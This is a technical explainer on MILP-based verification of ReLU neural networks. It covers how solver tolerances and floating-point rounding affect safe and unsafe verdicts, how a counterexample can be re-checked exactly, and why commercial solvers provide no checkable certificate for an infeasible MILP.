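# Checkable counterexamples and unchecked safety verdicts in MILP-based neural network verification

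## What does a MILP verifier claim when it says "safe" or "unsafe"?

Neural network verification tries to determine whether a trained network has a stated property on every input in a given set. Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. An image classifier can label nearly all of its test images correctly and still mislabel a copy of one with changes too small to see. Such a copy is called an adversarial example. An attack program can find adversarial examples, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. A complete verifier aims to give a definite answer about whether the property holds. One family of complete verifiers translates the network into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which is a set of linear constraints over variables, some of which must be whole numbers. These verifiers then pass the program to a MILP solver, which is general-purpose optimisation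 software.

### The question as a search

A verification problem consists of a network f, a condition P that defines the allowed inputs, and a condition Q that the outputs should meet. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) states the problem as whether Q(f(x)) holds for every x that satisfies P(x). Its example comes from ACAS Xu, the field's oldest benchmark, which models an aircraft controller. The network takes five measurements of the aircraft and an intruder, such as distance, angles and relative speeds, and picks one of five advisories. One property requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and closing in. For image classifiers, the usual property is robustness, which means that every image within some small distance ε of a given image gets the same label.

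No program can try all the inputs one by one, so verifiers search for an input x that satisfies P and violates Q. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) define robustness this way for their verifier MIPVerify. A network is robust around an image exactly when no allowed perturbation gives a wrong label a higher score than the right one. Cordeiro and colleagues note that VNN-LIB, the field's standard query language, can express only such searches, so users have to negate their property by hand before submitting it.

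An unsafe verdict (SAT, for "satisfiable") is the claim that some allowed input violates the property. The verifier normally supplies such an input, called a counterexample, and one is enough to back the verdict. A safe verdict (UNSAT) is the claim that no allowed input violates it. For a MILP verifier, this means that the MILP is infeasible, so no solution satisfies all of its constraints.

### Encoding a ReLU

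These networks alternate linear layers with simple nonlinear functions. A linear layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants, which linear equations can express directly. The nonlinear function is most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Encoding ReLU requires a whole-number variable because of its kink at zero.

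Suppose that z, the number entering a ReLU, always lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, with l < 0 < u. Tjeng and colleagues encode the output y with four inequalities and one binary variable a:

```
y ≥ z        y ≥ 0        y ≤ u·a        y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)        a ∈ {0, 1}
```

If a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, which together with the second gives y = 0. The first then gives z ≤ 0, and the fourth becomes y ≤ z − l, which excludes nothing because z is at least l. If a = 1, the fourth inequality becomes y ≤ z, which together with the first gives y = z. The second then gives z ≥ 0, and the third excludes nothing. In both cases, y equals ReLU(z) exactly. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, a 2025 paper, still uses the same four constraints and one binary variable per neuron.

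A neuron needs a binary variable only if its input can take both signs. If u ≤ 0 the output is always zero, and if l ≥ 0 it is always z; neurons of either kind are called stable. Each unstable neuron can in the worst case double the number of cases to examine, so verification time depends far more on the number of unstable neurons than on the size of the network. In one handwritten-digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues found that on average only about 121 were unstable under the allowed perturbation. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) reports that with hundreds of unstable neurons, the bounds are generally inaccurate even with a powerful commercial solver.

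The verifier has to compute l and u before the main search. The quick way is interval arithmetic, which uses the range of each input to work out the smallest and largest value each weighted sum could have, and carries these ranges forward layer by layer. The resulting bounds are loose because the method allows every term to take its worst value at once, even where the terms depend on each other. A slower method that gives tighter bounds is to relax the encoding by letting each a be any number from 0 to 1, then minimise and maximise z subject to the constraints. Without whole-number requirements, each of these problems is an ordinary linear program (LP), which is much easier to solve than a MILP. MIPVerify starts with interval arithmetic and uses LPs only for neurons whose sign the intervals don't determine.

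These bounds are also claims. An upper bound u is the claim that no allowed input pushes z above u. If that claim is false, the encoding leaves out part of the network's behaviour before the search begins.

### A toy network

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show all of this:

N(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x in [−1, 1].

One of the two terms is always zero and the other is the size of x, so N(x) = |x|. The true maximum is 1, at x = 1 and x = −1. Both neurons receive a number between −1 and 1, so l = −1 and u = 1 for each, and the encoding reads:

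```
−1 ≤ x ≤ 1
y1 ≥ x       y1 ≥ 0       y1 ≤ a1       y1 ≤ x + (1 − a1)
y2 ≥ −x      y2 ≥ 0       y2 ≤ a2       y2 ≤ −x + (1 − a2)
a1, a2 ∈ {0, 1}
N = y1 + y2
```

To ask whether the output stays below some threshold, the verifier adds the negation of that property as one more constraint.

| Property, for all x in [−1, 1] | Constraint added | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| N(x) < 1.1 | y1 + y2 ≥ 1.1 | Safe: the MILP is infeasible |
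| N(x) < 0.9 | y1 + y2 ≥ 0.9 | Unsafe: x = 1 is a counterexample |
| N(x) < 1 + 10⁻⁷ | y1 + y2 ≥ 1 + 10⁻⁷ | Safe, by a margin of 10⁻⁷ |

The toy example also shows how a bad bound can produce a false "safe" verdict. If a faulty bounding step sets u to 0.8 for both neurons, the constraints y1 ≥ x and y1 ≤ 0.8·a1 exclude every x above 0.8, and their mirror images exclude every x below −0.8. The solver then correctly finds that the MILP has no solution with an output of at least 0.9, but the verifier reports the false property N(x) < 0.9 as safe because the MILP no longer describes the network.

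### Branch and bound

MILP solvers work by branch and bound. The solver first solves the LP relaxation, in which the binaries may take fractional values. Every feasible point of the MILP is also feasible for the relaxation, so if the relaxation is infeasible, the MILP is too. If the relaxation has a solution in which every binary is 0 or 1, that solution is a feasible point of the MILP. Otherwise the solver picks a binary with a fractional value, splits the problem into one case where it is fixed at 0 and another where it is fixed at 1, and treats each case the same way. The best feasible point found so far is called the incumbent. According to the primer on mixed integer programming from Gurobi, a commercial solver that MIPVerify and other verifiers use, a case can be discarded if its relaxation is infeasible or if the best value of its relaxation is worse than the incumbent's. The cases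 where the splitting ends are the leaves of the tree, and a safe verdict requires every leaf to be infeasible.

On the toy network, the search is short. With fractional binaries, y1 can be at most (1 + x)/2 and y2 at most (1 − x)/2, and these bounds add up to 1 for every x. Requiring an output of at least 1.1 therefore makes the first relaxation infeasible, and the search tree has a single leaf. (The multipliers that combine the constraints into such a contradiction form a Farkas vector, which is used to build most certificates of infeasibility.) If the required output is at least 0.9, the relaxation might return x = 0 with both binaries, y1 and y2 all at ½, for a total output of 1, although N(0) is 0. The solver then branches. Fixing a1 = 0 forces y1 = 0 and x ≤ 0, and x = −1 with a2 = 1 and y2 = 1 meets every constraint. The verifier reports x = −1 as its counterexample.

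The solver's output depends on how the verifier poses the problem. If the problem is only to find a violation, a solver that finishes returns either a point or the status INFEASIBLE, which Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* explains as "Model was proven to be infeasible."

The verifier can also pose an optimisation problem, such as "maximise y1 + y2". The solver then returns an incumbent and a dual bound, which is a claim that no feasible point does better than a stated number. According to Gurobi's *MIP Logging*, the true optimum lies between the incumbent's objective value and the bound. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) describes MIPVerify as minimising the correct label's lead over its closest rival and treating the network as robust if the minimum is positive.

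A verifier that optimises can stop before it finds the exact optimum. For the toy, an incumbent of 1 refutes N(x) < 0.9, and a dual bound below 1.1 establishes N(x) < 1.1. Gurobi has settings that stop the run when the incumbent or the bound reaches a chosen value. Gurobi's *Parameter Reference* advises users to build a small tolerance into that value because of round-off in the bound. If time runs out while the incumbent and the dual bound are on opposite sides of the threshold, the verifier cannot give a verdict.

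### Rounding and tolerances

All of the above assumes exact arithmetic, but ordinary solvers compute in floating point, which stores each number with a fixed count of significant digits and rounds after each operation. In double precision, the format that Gurobi uses internally, the relative error of one rounding is at most 2⁻⁵³, or about 10⁻¹⁶. Even so, a small number can be lost when it is added to a much larger one, so the order of a sum can change its result. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰, which comes to 0 when computed from left to right and 2020 when the two large numbers are cancelled first.

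Solvers allow small constraint violations because requiring exact satisfaction would rule out good solutions due to such errors. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives the current defaults. A solution may violate a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶, and an integer variable may lie up to 10⁻⁵ from a whole number. The dual constraints, which the solver uses to test whether an LP solution is optimal, also have a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. These tolerances are absolute, so they do not scale with the numbers in the problem. When optimising, the solver may also stop once the gap between incumbent and dual bound is small enough; an option list for Gurobi puts the default at 10⁻⁴, relative to the size of the objective.

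The property N(x) < 1 + 10⁻⁷ falls inside these margins. The point x = 1, y1 = 1, y2 = 0 violates the added constraint by 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the solver's tolerance, so the solver may return it as a solution and the verifier may report a true property as unsafe. The solver may also correctly report infeasibility. According to Gurobi's manual, a solver can report a model with the contradictory constraints x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10⁻¹⁰ as feasible on one run and infeasible on another. The result can depend on the algorithm, or on whether a simplification step has already fixed a variable that could otherwise have moved within the tolerance. Posing the toy example as an optimisation problem does not help at default settings. With a gap of 10⁻⁴, the solver may stop at an incumbent of 1 and a dual bound of 1.0001, which does not settle whether the maximum is below 1 + 10⁻⁷.

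Tolerances can lead a solver to err towards "safe" as well as "unsafe", even though by definition they only let in extra points and never shut any out. Gurobi's manual notes that the solver will not explicitly search for the slightly infeasible points it would accept. If the tolerance is set very low, the solver "may falsely conclude that a problem is infeasible", according to AIMMS's *GUROBI General Feasibility*, the documentation of a modelling system that calls Gurobi. Some models are also ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors grow large in the systems of equations the solver works through. When those errors reach the size of the tolerance, according to Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning*, there is no way of knowing whether the current solution is truly feasible.

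The tolerance on integer variables matters especially for ReLUs. Gurobi illustrates it with the constraint x ≤ 10⁶·y, where y is a binary variable meant to switch x off. The solver accepts y = 0.0000099999 as zero, which still allows x to reach 9.999. In the ReLU encoding, u takes the place of 10⁶. The toy example has u = 1, so a neuron that is supposedly off can output at most about 10⁻⁵. With u = 1,000, the output could be 0.01, enough to matter when two labels have close scores. Tight bounds therefore make the answer more accurate as well as faster to compute.

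### The exact network and the deployed network

So far "the network" has meant the exact network, a mathematical function on real numbers. A product runs the deployed network, which is the same weights evaluated by a particular program on a particular chip, with rounding at each step and sums taken in a particular order. A safe verdict may fail to hold for the deployed network for two reasons. The verdict may be wrong about the exact network because of rounding and tolerances in the solver, or because of an invalid bound l or u. The exact network may also differ from the deployed one because of rounding when the network runs.

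Zombori and colleagues point out that most of the literature implicitly verifies the exact network. They add that most complete verifiers do not fully guarantee their results even for that network, because they compute in floating point without hard guarantees of precision. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also distinguishes rounding in the network's execution from rounding in the certifier's own computation, and lists α,β-CROWN and Marabou among the well-known verifiers that assume real arithmetic in both.

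Even if a verifier's own calculation is exact, its verdict can be wrong for the network as it runs in floating point. Murray examined a formally verified certifier that calculates in exact fractions. It is not a MILP verifier, but bounds how fast a network's output can change. Its certificates are correct for the exact network, but Murray found pairs of inputs that it had guaranteed would be classified the same and that the network classified differently when run in 32-bit floating point. For ordinarily trained networks, these failures occurred only when the two inputs were between roughly 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ apart. These distances are far below any perturbation of practical interest, so the example is better evidence that the gap exists than that it is dangerous. Murray names one MILP-based tool, FMIPVerify, that accounts for rounding in the network's execution; its developers evaluated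 it on networks for images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels.

A computer evaluates the toy network N without error on every floating-point input, because negating a number involves no rounding and one of the two terms in the sum is always zero. The deployed network therefore matches the exact one on these inputs, so any error in verifying N(x) < 1 + 10⁻⁷ comes from the solver.

In practice, a single exact network usually has several deployed versions. Jia and Rinard ran the same weights through five implementations of convolution, the main operation in image networks. All five are available through the software library PyTorch, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics chips. On the test images, the implementations usually had different rounding errors from the first layer on. The file a verifier reads does not specify which implementation to model, because ONNX, the usual exchange format for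 networks, lacks the necessary detail, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

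## How is a claimed counterexample re-checked, and how exact is the check?

An unsafe verdict is a claim about one input, so anyone who has the network can check it by running the network on that input. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats rounding errors in a verifier as less of a problem when it reports a counterexample than when it reports that none exists.

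A MILP solver returns more than an input, however. Its solution gives a value to every variable in the program, including the output of each hidden neuron and each binary. These values satisfy the constraints only up to the solver's tolerances, so the output in the solution can differ from the output that the network computes. A sound check therefore takes only the input from the solver and works out everything else again:

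1. Keep the input values and discard the rest of the solution, including the hidden-layer values, the binaries and the claimed output.
2. Round each input value to a number that the network can receive. Gurobi works in double precision (64 bits), while most networks take single-precision inputs (32 bits).
3. Test whether the rounded input belongs to the allowed set, with no tolerance.
4. Evaluate the network on the rounded input.
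5. Test whether the resulting output violates the property.

The rounding has to come before the membership test because it can move an input outside the set. The solver's tolerance can also put an input outside the set. On the toy network, where x must lie in [−1, 1], a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ may return x = 1.0000005. The nearest single-precision number is also above 1, so the input fails step 3. The checker can then change x to 1 and continue, because the check doesn't depend on where an input came from.

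For image classifiers, step 3 usually checks whether every pixel is within ε of the original. Jia and Rinard note that this test has a clear meaning on any machine that follows the IEEE-754 standard for floating-point arithmetic. It takes one subtraction per pixel and a maximum, so rounding errors cannot build up. Their program still had to move the limits for each pixel inwards, one representable number at a time, until they respected ε in both single and double precision. A checker that computes with fractions can skip this adjustment.

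Allowing a tolerance in step 3 would mean checking the property on a slightly larger set, where it may be false even if it is true on the stated set. The checker could then accept a "counterexample" to a true property. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give this as the reason the field's annual competition changed its rules. Earlier editions accepted small violations of the constraints, so two contradictory verdicts could in principle both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers tested the submitted inputs with no tolerance.

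### What the checker has to get right

Steps 2 to 5 do not use the solver. Its tolerances, the bounds l and u, the ReLU encoding and any bugs in the branching code can affect which input the verifier proposes, but not whether that input is a counterexample. An input that passes these steps is just as valid if it came from a faulty program or a random guess.

The checker has to read the network and the property correctly, and it should read the originals, because verification tools often rewrite both before they start. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) describes a framework that prepares problems for 13 verifiers, including MIPVerify. The framework merges some layers into others, and it can turn a general property into a robustness question about a network with extra layers at the end. Checking a counterexample against the original network and property can catch errors in such rewriting.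 It can also catch a user's mistake in negating the property by hand for VNN-LIB, if the mistake leads the verifier to report an input that does not violate the intended property.

A checker can also misread the original network and property files. According to Ladner and colleagues, the first version of VNN-LIB had no standard parser, so tool developers wrote their own, and these differed subtly in the syntax they accepted. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX documentation describes convolution in one sentence, without a mathematical definition. A checker's developer has to settle such details, but this is far less work than making sure a whole MILP solver is correct.

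### Two checks on the toy network

Suppose that the verifier has to find a violation of N(x) < 0.9, and the solver returns x = 0.93749999999 with y1 = 0.9375001 and y2 = 0. The checker throws away y1 and y2. The single-precision number nearest to x is 15/16, which lies in [−1, 1]. The network gives

N(15/16) = ReLU(15/16) + ReLU(−15/16) = 15/16 + 0 = 15/16.

This is at least 9/10, because 15 × 10 = 150 and 9 × 16 = 144. No step after the choice of x involved rounding, so these two lines are a complete proof that the property is false. A reader can check the proof by hand without knowing which solver produced the input.

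The property N(x) < 1 + 10⁻⁷ is true, but its margin of 10⁻⁷ is smaller than the solver's tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so the solver may report a violation. For example, it may return x = 1, a1 = 1, a2 = 0, y1 = 1.0000001 and y2 = 0. The hidden value y1 breaks the constraints y1 ≤ a1 and y1 ≤ x + (1 − a1) by 10⁻⁷, which is too little for the solver to reject the solution. The output in the solution then equals the threshold. When the checker discards y1 and evaluates the network at x = 1, it gets N(1) = 1, which is below 1 + 10⁻⁷, so the reported violation is a false alarm.

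Step 5 needs the same care as the evaluation. Single precision has no number between 1 and about 1 + 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so a checker that stores the threshold 1 + 10⁻⁸ in that format will round it to 1. N(1) = 1 then reaches the rounded threshold, and the checker confirms a violation of a property that actually holds. Storing the threshold as a fraction avoids this.

### The cost of an exact evaluation

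A ReLU network is easy to evaluate once in exact arithmetic, although many other computations are not. Every floating-point number is a whole number multiplied by a power of two, so it is an exact fraction. For example, a weight of 0.1 in single precision is 13,421,773/2²⁷, slightly more than a tenth, and the exact network uses this fraction as its weight. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) likewise define weights and biases as rational numbers. They call a satisfying assignment an efficient proof of an unsafe verdict, since one can check it by running it through the network.

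A ReLU network only adds, multiplies and compares numbers with zero. Sums and products of fractions are fractions, so a program that uses whole numbers of unlimited length can compute the output exactly. Max pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, needs only comparisons.

Only the length of the numbers grows. Adding ordinary fractions can make the denominator very long; for example, 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 needs a denominator of 105. When all denominators are powers of two, the sum needs only the largest of them. Multiplying two numbers adds their lengths, so each layer lengthens the numbers by about the length of a weight, plus a few digits for the sum.

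If single-precision weights are each either zero or between 2⁻¹⁰ and 1 in magnitude, they are all multiples of 2⁻³³. Each product then adds up to 33 binary digits, and summing 1,000 products adds about 10 more. With biases of similar precision, ten such layers add roughly 430 binary digits, or about 130 decimal digits. More extreme weights can make the numbers longer, but a weight can add at most 277 binary digits per layer, because every finite single-precision number is a multiple of 2⁻¹⁴⁹ and smaller than 2¹²⁸. In either case, the length grows roughly in proportion to the network's depth.

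The networks in the ACAS Xu benchmark have 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters, according to Ladner and colleagues. An exact evaluation takes about 13,000 multiplications of numbers a few hundred digits long, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. Convolutional networks take longer because they use each weight at many positions in the image. The check is still a single pass through the network, whereas the search that found the input may have examined a great many cases.

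Cordeiro and colleagues report that exact arithmetic limits the speed of a checker written in the programming language Imandra. But that program checks proofs of safe verdicts, and each proof covers an entire search tree.

Some networks cannot be checked with exact fractions alone. The sigmoid and softmax functions, which both occur in networks used at VNN-COMP, use exponentials, whose values are generally not fractions. Batch normalisation, a common rescaling step, divides by a square root, which may not be a fraction either. DNNV can absorb this step into the weights of a neighbouring layer, but if it rounds the new weights, the resulting network differs slightly from the original.

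### Interval evaluation

Alternatively, the checker can compute in floating point and track the possible error by replacing each number with an interval that contains the true value. After every operation, it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, which is called outward rounding. With two decimal digits, 2/3 becomes [0.66, 0.67]. The final interval is certain to contain the network's exact output.

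The technique is related to the interval arithmetic that verifiers use to compute l and u, where intervals widen quickly because they start from a whole range of inputs. The checker's results are much tighter because it starts from a single input, so only rounding errors can widen its intervals.

If the interval for the toy network's output at x = 15/16 were [0.93749, 0.93751], every number in it would be above 0.9, which would confirm the counterexample. An interval of [0.89999, 0.90001] includes numbers on both sides of 0.9, so the checker would have to repeat the evaluation with more digits. If the true output is exactly 0.9, more digits may never show whether it exceeds 0.9, but exact fractions will. A checker for ReLU networks might therefore use intervals first and switch to fractions in close cases.

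Jia and Rinard note that some methods for certifying robustness already use upper and lower rounding bounds to cover errors in the deployed network. These methods assume that the network computes each weighted sum directly. Jia and Rinard expect the approach to extend to faster methods such as Winograd convolution, which rearranges the calculation and has larger rounding errors. When they wrote, nobody had studied how well that would work.

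### When the check fails

A failed check shows only that the tested input is not a counterexample, so it is no evidence that the property is true. On the toy network, x = 1/2 does not violate N(x) < 0.9, but the property is still false.

Agate's developer reported that a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples had made the tool's counterexamples invalid at VNN-COMP 2026. On a benchmark about the remaining life of aircraft equipment, the organisers penalised 17 of Agate's results and accepted none of its counterexamples, while eight other tools each produced accepted counterexamples on 17 instances. On ACAS Xu, the organisers penalised 46 of Agate's results, and the best tools found 47 counterexamples. Most of the properties that Agate reported as unsafe were therefore probably unsafe, even though the inputs it supplied did not prove it.

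How a verifier should respond to a false alarm depends on the cause. Many verifiers use an over-approximation, a simplified description that includes every output the network can produce and some that it cannot. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains that such a verifier can report an input as a counterexample even though its true output satisfies the property. This is normal during branch and bound, and the verifier responds by splitting the case further, which tightens the approximation.

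When a MILP solver reports a solution, every binary is already a whole number within the solver's tolerance, so the solver may have nothing left to split. One remedy is to fix the binaries at exact whole numbers and solve the remaining linear program in exact arithmetic. In the false alarm above, fixing a1 = 1 and a2 = 0 forces y1 = x and y2 = 0, so an output of at least 1 + 10⁻⁷ would need an x above 1, which is impossible. The verifier can discard this case, but it must still rule out the other combinations of a1 and a2 before it can report the property as safe.

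Another remedy is to require a larger violation. If the solver has to find an output of at least 1 + 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁵ on the toy network, errors of around 10⁻⁶ can no longer make x = 1 look like a solution. Deeper networks may need a wider margin because errors can grow from layer to layer. But the search can then miss real violations smaller than the margin, so finding nothing does not establish the original property.

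A verifier should answer "unknown" when it cannot resolve a case. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) gives the rule for properties that a network can violate in several ways, such as by giving an image any one of nine wrong labels. The verifier should answer "unsafe" as soon as it finds that one violation is possible, "safe" only after it proves that all of them are impossible, and "unknown" otherwise. The paper states this rule while describing a bug in an open-source verifier's MILP code for such properties.

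When a verifier reports a violation, DNNV runs the network on the returned input to confirm that the property fails, according to Shriver and colleagues. Other tools leave this check to the user. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested general software verifiers, which are not MILP-based and analyse the network as program code. Two of them, CBMC and ESBMC, gave wrong unsafe verdicts, which the researchers identified by running the network on the reported inputs. A third gave 82 wrong unsafe verdicts without inputs, which made them as hard to check as safe verdicts. The researchers knew they were wrong only because the benchmark had known answers.

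### Exact or deployed?

In step 4, "evaluate the network" can mean evaluating the exact network or a deployed one. Using the fractions and intervals described above tests the exact network. DNNV and VNN-COMP run the network in ordinary floating point, so they test one deployed version of it.

The two tests can give opposite answers. Consider an artificial network with one hidden neuron,

M(x) = ReLU(x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴, for x in [0, 1],

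and the property M(x) < 0.5. In exact arithmetic M(x) = x, so x = 1 is a counterexample. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 is not representable and rounds to 2²⁴, which makes the output 0. The same happens for every other x in the set. The exact network violates the property, and the single-precision network satisfies it on all allowed inputs. In double precision, x = 1 is a counterexample again.

Ordinary networks rarely contain such large constants, so for them the two tests should disagree only when the output is very close to the threshold. Solvers can easily produce such cases, because a search for any violation may stop at one that barely crosses the threshold. Cordeiro and colleagues cite reports of counterexamples from VNN-COMP benchmarks that do not hold on a floating-point implementation of the same network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP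 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that some of the competition's counterexamples held on one machine and failed on another.

Naming the software may not be enough to make a floating-point check repeatable. Cordeiro and colleagues list several reasons the same network can give different outputs. Parallel execution can vary the results, and some programs merge layers to save time. Others choose between several convolution algorithms at run time, and ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running ONNX files, does not let users set which one it uses.

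For the 2026 competition, the organisers re-ran every submitted input with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on an ordinary processor and ignored any output supplied by the tool. A counterexample counted as correct if it violated the property in this run. If it missed a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, they classed it separately as "correct with tolerance". Ladner and colleagues explain that rounding may cause a mathematically valid counterexample to fail narrowly in the reference run. But the tolerance also admits false alarms. For example, the property N(x) < 1 + 10⁻⁷ is true, but the input x = 1 would qualify as a counterexample within tolerance because it misses a violation by only 10⁻⁷. The organisers acknowledge that their fixed set-up makes the results reproducible, but that the validity of borderline cases still depends on the implementation.

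The right test depends on the claim. Checking whether a MILP verifier was right about the exact network requires an exact or interval evaluation. A violation found in floating point does not refute a safe verdict about that network, since rounding may have caused it. To check whether a product can misbehave, the test has to run the product's own software on its own hardware. Anyone who publishes a counterexample should therefore state which network they evaluated and, for a deployed one, the numerical precision, software version and processor. They should also give the size of the violation. At x = 15/16 the toy network exceeds 0.9 by 0.0375, far more than any rounding error in single precision, so that counterexample holds for both the exact network and the deployed one.

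## Why does a "safe" verdict come with nothing to check?

A checker can test an unsafe verdict by running the network on one input, but a safe verdict covers every input in the allowed set, and trying them one at a time soon becomes impossible. For the single-input toy network, a computer could try all of the roughly two billion single-precision numbers in [−1, 1]. With two inputs there would be more than four quintillion pairs, and an image classifier has hundreds or thousands of inputs. Evidence for a safe verdict therefore has to be an argument that covers many inputs at once. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) argues that in safety-critical settings every UNSAT verdict should come with evidence that others can check independently, which MILP solvers do not normally supply.

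### Short proofs and NP = coNP

Complexity theory gives one reason to expect such arguments to be long. A yes/no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly, where "short" means that the proof's length grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is a question in NP, because the counterexample itself is such a proof. If a counterexample exists, a short one exists, because finding the input is a linear program once each neuron is fixed as on or off, and a feasible linear program whose data are fractions always has a solution in reasonably short fractions.

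The question is also NP-complete, which means a program can quickly translate any other question in NP into one about a ReLU network. According to Isac and colleagues, this holds even for properties that only set upper and lower limits on the inputs and outputs.

For example, a logical formula made up of clauses such as "p or q or not r", all of which must hold, can be translated into a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. The output for this clause is 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)), which is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. Each variable also has an output, p − ReLU(2p − 1) for p, which is zero only when the variable is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes every clause output 1 and every variable output 0 is an assignment that makes the formula true. If the verifier searches for such an input, a safe verdict means that no assignment makes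 the formula true.

The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has a short proof. If all safe ReLU instances had short proofs, then all formulas that can never be true would have them too, and so would the "no" answers to every other question in NP. NP and coNP would then be equal. Isac and colleagues point out that whether they are equal is a major open problem, and most complexity theorists expect that they are not.

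This argument concerns only the length of proofs in the worst case, so it doesn't rule out certificates or apply to any particular network. The toy property N(x) < 1.1, for example, has a one-line proof, since adding the four upper bounds on y1 and y2 gives 2(y1 + y2) ≤ 2.

The length of a proof also depends on which steps it may use. Most solvers for logical formulas rely on a rule called resolution, which needs proofs of exponential length to show that n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes with at most one pigeon in each. A proof with linear inequalities can add up one constraint per pigeon and one per hole to get the contradiction n + 1 ≤ n.

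A solver that finishes its search has taken only as many steps as it had time for. A record of those steps, with a checkable reason for each, would be a proof not much longer than the search. Complexity theory can therefore explain why a solver may never reach a safe verdict on some networks, but not why it returns no proof when it does reach one.

### The steps behind the verdict

The practical reason is that "infeasible" is the result of many separate calculations, and the solver keeps no usable record of most of them. An error in any of these steps can make the verdict wrong:

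| Step | What has to be true | What a user of Gurobi or CPLEX gets |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds l and u | No allowed input takes a neuron outside them | Dual values if the bound comes from an LP, only a number if it comes from a MILP |
| Presolve | If the original program has a solution, so does the simplified one | The size of the simplified program |
| Cuts | No cut removes a solution whose binaries are whole numbers | The number of cuts of each type |
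| LP at each leaf | The LP is infeasible, or its best value is too poor to matter | No proof for the leaves of a MILP search |
| Branching and pruning | The leaves together cover every combination of the binaries | The number of cases explored |

Besides using interval arithmetic and LPs, MIPVerify can compute the bounds by running full MILP solves and stopping them early, according to Zombori and colleagues. A MILP solve that stops early yields only a dual bound, so the main search can depend on the results of other unchecked searches.

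A neuron gets no binary variable if its bounds show that it is stable. A bound with the wrong sign therefore deletes one of the neuron's two cases before the search begins, and the solver cannot recover that case by branching. Gokavarapu notes that the encoding of a whole network is exact provided that the bounds are valid for every neuron.

Before a solver starts to branch, it simplifies the program in a step called presolve, which removes redundant constraints, substitutes variables and tightens coefficients. According to slides by Gurobi (2022), presolve can do more for a MILP than for an LP, partly because it does not have to preserve duality. The solver must be able to translate a feasible point of the simplified program back into the original variables, which a counterexample requires. It doesn't have to translate back a dual solution, so it can discard the kind of information that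 a proof of infeasibility consists of.

Presolve can also introduce errors. Gurobi warns that aggregation, which uses equations to eliminate variables, can in rare cases let numerical errors accumulate, and that turning it off can make solutions more accurate.

Cuts are extra linear constraints that remove fractional solutions of the relaxation but should leave every whole-number solution in place. They make the search much shorter. A proof that uses a cut must also show that the cut is valid, which may depend on earlier cuts.

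### What commercial solvers export

For linear programs, commercial solvers do provide certificates of infeasibility. Gurobi's *Linear Constraint Attributes* describes two attributes that a user can request when an LP is infeasible. FarkasDual is a Farkas vector with one multiplier for each constraint. Multiplying the constraints by these numbers and adding them up gives a single inequality that no values within the variables' bounds can satisfy. FarkasProof is the smallest amount by which values within those bounds violate this inequality.

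CPLEX, IBM's competing solver, has a similar routine. IBM's *CPXXdualfarkas and CPXdualfarkas* says it works only on linear programs that the dual simplex algorithm has found infeasible, and describes it as an advanced routine with a higher risk of incorrect use. *Infeasibility certificates*, in the documentation for the modelling language JuMP, notes that many linear solvers, including Gurobi, don't give explicit access to the part of a certificate that belongs to the variables' bounds. A checker can work out this part from the combined inequality, though.

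The documentation describes no equivalent of the Farkas proof for MILPs. According to the Gurobi manual, the setting that switches on the Farkas data "Only affects linear programming (LP) models", and Gurobi provides dual values for constraints only if the model is continuous and convex. AIMMS likewise limits the option for CPLEX to LPs and relaxed MILPs. AIMMS's *Farkas Infeasibility Proof* adds that even for an LP, the proof is unavailable if presolve has already detected the infeasibility, so the user has to turn presolve off and solve the problem again.

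Gurobi introduced Farkas proofs for LPs in version 4.5, in 2011. Gurobi's summary of key features, which runs to version 14.0 (released in November 2026), lists no equivalent for MILPs. Gurobi's *What's New* describes version 14.0 as faster and more precise in its solutions, and it also mentions no certificate of infeasibility for MILPs. More precise solutions help with unsafe verdicts, as does the IntegralityFocus setting, which makes Gurobi look for solutions that remain nearly feasible when every integer variable is rounded to a whole number. When Gurobi reports "infeasible", it returns no solution for either of these to improve.

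Both solvers can reduce an infeasible MILP to a smaller infeasible one. Gurobi computes an irreducible inconsistent subsystem, which is a set of constraints that contradict each other but become consistent if any one is removed. CPLEX has a conflict refiner, which IBM says also works on models with integer variables. These tools help users find mistakes in a model, but they output a list of constraints without a proof that the constraints contradict each other. Users still have to trust the floating-point solver for that.

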